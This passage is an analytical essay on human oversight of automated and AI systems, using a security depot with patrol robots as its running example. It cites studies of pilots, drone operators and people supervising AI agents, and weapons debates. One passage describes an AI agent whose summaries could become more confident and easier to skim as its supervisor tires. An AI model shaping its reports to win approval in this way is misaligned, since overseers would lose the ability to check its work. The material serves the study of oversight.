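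Requiring human consent can fail too. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) studied 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who each flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation carried it out wrongly. Pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not refuse the action. They were most likely to miss the automation's errors when it did more than they expected.

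Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that pilots tend to check only the changes they expect. For example, when a pilot enters a new runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the descent, and a pilot who checks only the runway may never notice. A good approval request therefore lists everything the machine will change. If the depot's robot would leave the gate to play a warning, the guard should see both actions before he presses "yes".

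The guard also needs evidence that could prove the software wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. Participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault. They felt about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more faults on some tasks than on others. At the depot, ten seconds of uncropped video would give the guard a better chance of spotting a mistake than a cropped picture labelled "person".

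Supervisors tend to prefer consent. In *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most of those who favoured consent gave control as their reason. Preferences shifted towards a veto when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less. Time pressure and high workload are poor reasons to switch, because a busy supervisor is also more likely to let a short veto window run out.

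### Approval for actions that nobody can undo

An owner can save the guard's attention by requiring approval only for serious or irreversible actions. The machine has to ask before it acts, because asking after an irreversible action is "notification rather than control" (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026).

Yan tested whether people protect themselves better when they decide in advance which actions need approval. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group saw only the actions an AI model referred to them. The third group set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

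| Group | Average requests per person | Unwanted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Saw what the model referred | 10.0 | 54% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The rule-setters received fewer requests but were no stricter about them. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions sent to them for review. When the assistant asked to permanently delete an old timesheet, 59% of the rule-setters who saw the request agreed, compared with 35% of those who had to review every action. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered without anyone having to review it.

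The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show how people behave after hundreds of requests. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setters later than the other groups, so the comparison is not fully random. But the result is a reason to forbid actions an owner would never want, and to keep approval for cases that need judgment.

Deciding which actions are irreversible also takes work, because the answer can depend on the circumstances. A guard can normally reverse a pursuit by recalling the robot, but not if the robot has already chased someone into traffic. A list that an owner writes once, in an office, will miss some of these circumstances.

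### Locks and logs on changes of mode

A password, like the one that unlocks the Super aEgis II gun, stops an unauthorised person from giving a machine more autonomy. A log of who changed the mode, when and why makes it harder for a change to go unnoticed. Neither ensures that the person on duty knows which mode is active.

Olson describes two air crashes that show the danger. In 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to program a gentle three-degree descent. The autopilot was in a mode that treated their entry as a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway. In the 1994 Nagoya crash, which killed 264 people, a copilot accidentally switched an Airbus A300 into the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot commanded a climb while the pilots were trying to land, and its design did not let them override it by pushing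 against the controls.

A prominent display of the active mode and a message explaining what each entry would do might have helped both crews. A lock would not have, because both had authority to change modes. The Nagoya crew also needed a control that worked in every mode. These accidents are good evidence that mode confusion is dangerous, but they don't show how well any particular remedy works.

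Locks can be too slow in an emergency, since a base under attack may not have time to find two people with keys. One solution is an order that suspends human control for only a few minutes, which would also suit the Korean border guns. If the crew forgot to renew the order, human control would return automatically. The screen would need to show a countdown so that the change back did not surprise them.

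The log should also record the number of robots per guard, response times and expired veto windows, because guards can supervise less closely even when the mode stays the same.

### A limit on machines per supervisor

A limit works best if software enforces it, for example by refusing to start an eighth robot when the guard can handle seven. Owners should base the limit on difficult nights. In the earlier storm example, fan-out fell from ten robots to four, and keeping the guard busy no more than 70% of the time would lower the limit to two. Instead of using a fixed limit, the software could park some robots whenever more than two requests are waiting.

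The best evidence for parking some of the machines is what overloaded operators did unprompted. Cummings and Mitchell describe one who concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes before he noticed, and missed six targets. He eventually sent two drones home, but too late to save the mission. These two operators only illustrate the point, but the 2004 experiment also found that people took longer over most tasks with four drones than with two.

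A lower limit on robots per guard costs more, since halving the number doubles the staffing cost per robot. Parking robots during a storm also leaves parts of the site unwatched at a time when a burglar might prefer to come.

### Where to set the alert threshold

The threshold is the score above which software reports a shape as a person, so it determines which cases reach the guard. A higher threshold reduces false alerts but misses more people. The table compares two settings for the depot camera that records 10,000 moving objects a day, 100 of them people. The comparison assumes the guard judges alerts more carefully when he gets fewer.

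| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People the software reports | 95 | 85 |
| False alerts | 495 | 99 |
| Share of reported people the guard recognises | 80% | 95% |
| People the guard recognises | 76 | 81 |

The less sensitive setting catches more people, because the guard's extra care more than makes up for the software's extra misses. If the guard recognised 90% of these people at the lower threshold, the more sensitive setting would catch more. An owner therefore has to measure the guard and the software together.

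A single reliability figure isn't enough to determine whether automation helps people. McCarley and Wickens cite research suggesting that it can still help if it is right more than about 80% of the time, though they stress that this figure is far from absolute. At the lower threshold, the depot's software classifies 95% of all objects correctly, yet five in six of its alerts are false.

The higher threshold also hides 15 people a day from the guard, up from five. He could check a random sample of the objects the software ignored, but only about one in 650 would be a person, so checking 100 a day would reveal about one miss a week. Checking the objects that scored just below the threshold should reveal more misses, but not the people the software scored far below it.

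### False intruders

An owner needs cases with a known answer to measure what share of intruders a guard recognises. Airports create such cases through threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. A message then informs the screener that the picture was a test, whether they flagged it or missed it. Managers can use the results to calculate a detection rate, which they could not do from real bombs because those are too rare, and screeners get practice and feedback.

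Psychological research suggests that this could also sustain attention. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reported that volunteers searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did. Airports can't put false guns in half of all bags, so the benefit in practice is probably smaller. The same year, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger found that managers need to pool results from many test images, drawn from a large and varied library, before they can judge an individual screener.

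The arithmetic supports their advice. If a guard catches 16 of 20 false intruders, his true detection rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If he catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%.

The method could work for people who answer alerts from towers or patrol robots. At the quiet fence, where only one alert in 54 shows a real person, adding 20 false intruders a day would raise the share of alerts that show a human figure to about one in 18, giving the guard a better reason to look at each picture.

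Inserting test figures into a tower's camera pictures raises several difficulties, however. A bag passes the screener once, but a person walking near a tower appears on radar and several cameras, so a figure inserted into only one picture may look obviously fake. The system must also reveal the test before anyone drives an hour into the desert to investigate. Where real intruders are very rare, nearly every figure would be a test, and a guard might start to treat real people as tests too. Inserted figures also test only the guard, so someone has to walk past the tower to check whether the software reports people at all.

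### A machine that asks for help

A machine with adaptive autonomy works by itself while conditions are good and brings in a person when its confidence drops. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (2021) is an early proposal for small drones in emergency response. The drone would monitor its confidence in each detection and the general reliability of its vision software. When reliability fell, it would temporarily lower its autonomy and involve a person more. The paper outlines the approach without testing it and limits it to tasks where people have time to respond.

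A system that sends cases to a person only when its confidence is low will miss its confident mistakes. Yan measured this with software that sorts an AI agent's tools by what they can do, so that a user's rules can block them. Under rules meant to block whole categories, the software let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this only to 11% and raised the rate of needless interruptions from 4% to 7%. Only three of the 120 tools had confidence scores low enough to trigger a request. At the depot, a burglar labeled a deer with 98% confidence would not trigger a request either.

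This is why the drone proposal also monitors reliability. If the depot knows from tests that its software makes many mistakes in fog, each robot could send the guard every shape it detects on a foggy night, even those labelled with high confidence. But all the robots would be sending pictures at once, when the pictures were also hardest to judge. The depot would need an extra guard on foggy nights or would have to park some of its robots.

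### Earning autonomy and losing it

Under a staged release, a machine at first needs human approval for every action and gains freedom only when it meets criteria that the owner wrote beforehand. The depot's robot could not qualify for all alerts, because five in six are false. It might qualify for its clearest cases. It would then act unless a person vetoed the action within a set time, first in one zone and later across the site. Calling the police would still require a person's approval.

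The number of error-free cases the owner should require follows from a calculation known as the rule of three. If the robot were wrong in 1% of its clearest cases, the chance of seeing no error in 300 of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An error-free run of 300 therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the statement that the error rate is below 1%. In general:

*highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of error-free cases*

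| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed | Days at 60 clear cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 1 |
| 1% | 300 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 50 |

If an error occurs, the owner has to start again or collect more cases. With one error, the owner would need about 475 cases in total to rule out a 1% error rate.

The rule assumes that the guard notices every error. If he catches only half, 300 approvals rule out error rates above 2%, not above 1%. If he catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment, it would take about 2,200 approvals to support the 1% figure. An owner should plant errors to measure how many the guard catches before counting the guard's approvals as evidence.

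The cases must also be independent and resemble future ones. Three hundred pictures of the same delivery driver provide little more evidence than one, and a good record in July is weak evidence of how the robot will perform in January fog. The calculation also leaves out the people the robot missed, because it covers only the cases the robot raised.

Criteria for withdrawing autonomy can work faster. If the true error rate were 1%, a block of 50 cases would contain three or more errors only about 1.4% of the time. The depot could therefore require human approval again after three errors in 50 cases, or after a single error that caused serious harm. A software update, a new camera or a heavier workload for the guard should also restart the count.

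Once the guard no longer approves each warning, someone must still check a sample, or the errors that should trigger a withdrawal will go unnoticed. The owner must also keep enough guards to resume approval. If the first stage saves money by cutting those posts, the depot can't carry out its plan.

### Support for the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues propose a wider set of measures, which they call cognitive scaffolding, to help people oversee AI agents. They test none of these measures in the paper, but earlier work is relevant to several. The table groups the main proposals and adds a version for the depot.

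| Group | At the depot | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The guard records his own view before he sees the software's label | Other researchers have tested this with AI advice, but mostly outside security |
| Decision design | He reviews minor alerts in batches and approves serious actions one by one | Mixed: coding users reject more plans than single requests, but Yan's rule-setters blocked less |
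| Behavioural monitoring | Software plants errors and notes when he starts approving faster | Planted errors can measure attention; two of the other measures are new |
| Training and exercises | He regularly works a shift without the software | Practice at the task helps in vigilance experiments |
| Workload and scheduling | He takes breaks and changes tasks | Breaks helped in Mackworth's vigilance experiments |
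| Role design | His pay does not depend on how many requests he approves | Mostly argument and past cases, such as Uber's |

One of the new measures tracks whether a reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise. The other tracks whether an agent's summaries become more confident or easier to skim as its supervisor tires. Mitchell and colleagues worry about this because developers often train agents on human approval. If tired people approve such summaries without checking them, training could reward the agent for producing more.

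Some measures have drawbacks that the depot would notice quickly. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking a supervisor's attention is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge performance. A guard who knows that slow answers look diligent might wait ten seconds before pressing "yes". Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so an owner who chooses software by user ratings could end up with less careful guards.

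They prefer to combine several measures, because breaks, rotations and planted errors still work when a tired supervisor can't judge his own attention. That is plausible, but the combination needs its own test. A depot could introduce the measures on half of its shifts, plant the same errors on every shift, and compare how many the guards caught in each half.

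## Is a human approval step safer?

An owner who plants errors, schedules breaks and keeps spare guards is paying to make human approval work, but people disagree about whether this improves safety. Some hold that approval prevents harm and keeps somebody responsible. Others would let machines act once they have proved reliable, because tired people miss things and delays can be deadly. Critics of oversight rules add that many approvals were only ever nominal, so the phrase "human in the loop" obscures who is in control. Much of this debate is about soldiers, police and courts, and only some of it applies to guarding a site.

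### Why keep the approval step?

A person can work out what somebody is doing, while software compares sensor data with learned patterns. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the example of a child crouching by a road in a war zone. The child may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little to cause sensor errors, but rejects them for close combat among civilians. By that reasoning, a hospital entrance needs human judgment more than an empty depot at night.

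Ramos's main evidence is his own mistake. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. He authorised his men to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. The story is better evidence about responsibility, because someone knew that he had made the decision and could answer for it. It can't show that people make fewer mistakes than machines, and Ramos concedes that software might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports.

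Accuracy is not the main issue for some opponents of autonomous weapons. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), an article on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, on the principle that machines should not decide who lives or dies. *Crimes of Dispassion* also objects to scale, arguing that there are moral limits on how systematic violence should become, since colonial wars and genocide involved systematic violence.

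A depot guard who misjudges a delivery driver makes one mistake, but a software fault can repeat that mistake at every site the supplier serves. Human approval gives many people a separate chance to notice the fault.

### Why let reliable machines act?

Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons tend to compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and thinks rationally. Real soldiers are often tired or frightened, and their attention fades during a long watch. An owner can also test software on thousands of cases before using it, which is impossible with a guard's judgment. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula contends that well-designed weapons, used by experienced operators, can make the use of force more ethical, in which case a ban would lead to more deaths.

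Waiting for approval can also be dangerous. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes Ukraine's Octopus, an interceptor that destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. In a mass attack, requiring approval every time could let more drones through and kill more people. The article still supports human approval for slower, high-stakes decisions.

The argument about reliability applies to a depot better than the argument about speed does. If tests show that the robot tells drivers from burglars more accurately than the guard does, the owner needs a reason other than accuracy to keep the approval step.

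### When approval is only a label

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them, and none of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely. Green concludes that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. The policies then make flawed software look safe enough to use.

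Human approval steps can also shift blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief and the software companies blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to deploy such a system.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology. For example, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made a partial meltdown worse in 1979 by shutting off cooling pumps. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, but early news reports blamed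 the accident mainly on human error.

Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. American news coverage focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the sensors, which Airbus had already begun to replace on other aircraft.

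Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, which investigators traced to its software. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame because they couldn't see that the machine had failed, and because months of inquiry had taken place before the accidents became widely known. A depot guard would have similar protection if the log recorded the picture he saw and how long he had to judge it.

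Neither writer wants simply to remove people. Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, and Green opposes leaving governments to rely on algorithms alone. He would require an agency to justify its software in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. The public approval step doesn't apply to a private depot, but its owner could demand the same evidence from the supplier.

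### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a guard does when approving a warning. On average, the combinations did considerably better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, a small effect.

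The result depended on whether the human or the AI was better at the task to begin with. The table shows two tasks from the same study on which the AI was equally accurate.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When people had the final say, they made four more mistakes than the AI alone per hundred hotel reviews, but seventeen fewer per hundred birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. A guard who knows the regular drivers may therefore improve on the software's decisions, while a guard in a distant control room may make them worse.

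The average loss appears in two almost entirely separate sets of studies, though it may not apply to every generation of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the loss again across 420 more recent papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone but did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could test that shortfall, and AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, with only small human audits.

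In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The depot could likewise have software look for movement and a guard work out who is there. But the finding is exploratory, and border towers already divide the work this way, where nobody checks what the software misses.

Neither analysis compares approval with a veto, and both average over many kinds of error. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including to prevent rare but very harmful mistakes, even if AI is more accurate on average. Suppose the depot's robot, acting alone, makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 alerts. Nineteen are needless warnings, and one is a police call that ends with officers handcuffing a delivery driver. If the owner considers that call as bad as 50 needless warnings, the total harm is equivalent to 69 needless warnings.

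Suppose a guard must approve each action, and his slips raise the number of minor mistakes from 19 to 30. If he catches the wrong police call half the time, the total falls from 69 to 55 (30 + 0.5 × 50), so approval is worth having. If he catches it only 13.6% of the time, the rate at which testers refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, the total rises to about 73, and approval does more harm than good. He would have to catch 22% of such calls to break even.

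Automation bias can make experts miss such errors too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The paper also describes a study in which recruiters who had better AI read applications less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Guards may likewise become less reliable as the robots they supervise become more reliable.

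Some staff do catch errors. Green cites an evaluation which found that child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many mistakes made by software that helps them decide which families to investigate. But judges often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. A count of refusals would therefore be a poor measure of a guard's work. The Cipher Brief treats near-universal approval under heavy load as a warning sign, and that is a sensible reason to investigate. However, a quota of refusals might only add mistakes.

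### Twenty seconds in Gaza, and a ship

Military targeting shows how little an approval can involve. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites the Israeli magazine +972, which reported that early in the Gaza war, soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, software that identified suspected members of Hamas. The software was reportedly wrong up to 10% of the time. One officer told +972 that he spent about twenty seconds on each target. The Israeli army disputed this account and said analysts must examine each target independently.

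If the reported figures are right, an officer could approve a hundred targets in 33 minutes, and as many as ten might be the wrong people. In twenty seconds, an officer can tell a person from a deer but can hardly establish whether a man belongs to an armed group. The depot's guard has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. He may be able to see within ten seconds that somebody is at the fence, but he might need to phone a colleague to learn whether that person is allowed there.

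A check did stop a mistake in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. US forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which relays a CNN investigation, an analyst had entered information about the cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report.

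The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that the US called the operation off. The account comes from four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. If the account is accurate, people caught the error before anyone boarded, which supports keeping a human decision. But the analyst had already accepted the chatbot's guess, and others had acted on it, in an official format that made it look like any other intelligence.

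A security company could make the same mistake with alerts. If a guard forwards the software's label to the police as "intruder confirmed", the officers may think somebody has looked at the picture. The message should state whether a person or only the software identified the intruder.

### Can anyone undo the mistake?

Supporters of approval tend to think of irreversible actions, such as Ramos's order to fire, while supporters of autonomy tend to think of irreversible delays, such as one that lets a drone through. Both kinds of harm matter, and sorting actions by the harm that acting or delaying could do removes some of the disagreement.

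| | Delay does little harm | Delay can do lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong action is easy to undo | Playing a warning: choose the cheaper arrangement | Unlocking an exit in a fire: let the machine act |
| A wrong action is hard to undo | Calling the police about a trespasser: require approval | Shooting at a drone near people: hard case |

Most of a depot's decisions belong in the left-hand column, so the military argument for speed seldom applies to them. The ship also belonged there if it could wait another hour. A check was still useful because the aircraft could turn back until the boarding began.

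The main dispute is over cases where approval may come too late and a wrong shot may kill someone. An owner can make such cases rarer, for example by limiting automatic fire to a zone that people cannot enter. If that isn't possible, the choice depends on how often the machine is wrong, how often a person would notice the mistake in time, and whether killing someone requires a human decision.

### Does someone have to decide at the time?

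If tests showed that a guard's approvals prevented no harm, an owner who cares only about results would stop requiring them. Such tests could settle most disputes about warnings and patrols, but not the objection in principle to letting a machine kill, which applies to sentry guns however accurate they are.

Responsibility can also lie with people who made earlier decisions. A monograph from the US Army War College (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment across the whole process of engaging a target, instead of focusing on what an operator can do once a weapon is active. The Cipher Brief likewise argues that accountability cannot rest on an operator's last click under fire. This fits the moral crumple zone, since the people who chose the machine and decided how to staff it often had more control over the outcome than the person at the screen.

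Managers who set a robot's rules in advance cannot foresee every case. A manager who lets a robot chase intruders may be thinking of burglars, but the intruder could be a frightened child who has climbed the fence. A guard watching at the time could call the robot back. For pursuits, searches and anything involving force, there is therefore good reason to have both a manager who answers for the arrangement and a guard with the time and authority to refuse. If the guard approves a wrongful pursuit because he had twenty cameras to watch and only seven seconds to decide, an inquiry should begin with whoever gave him that workload.
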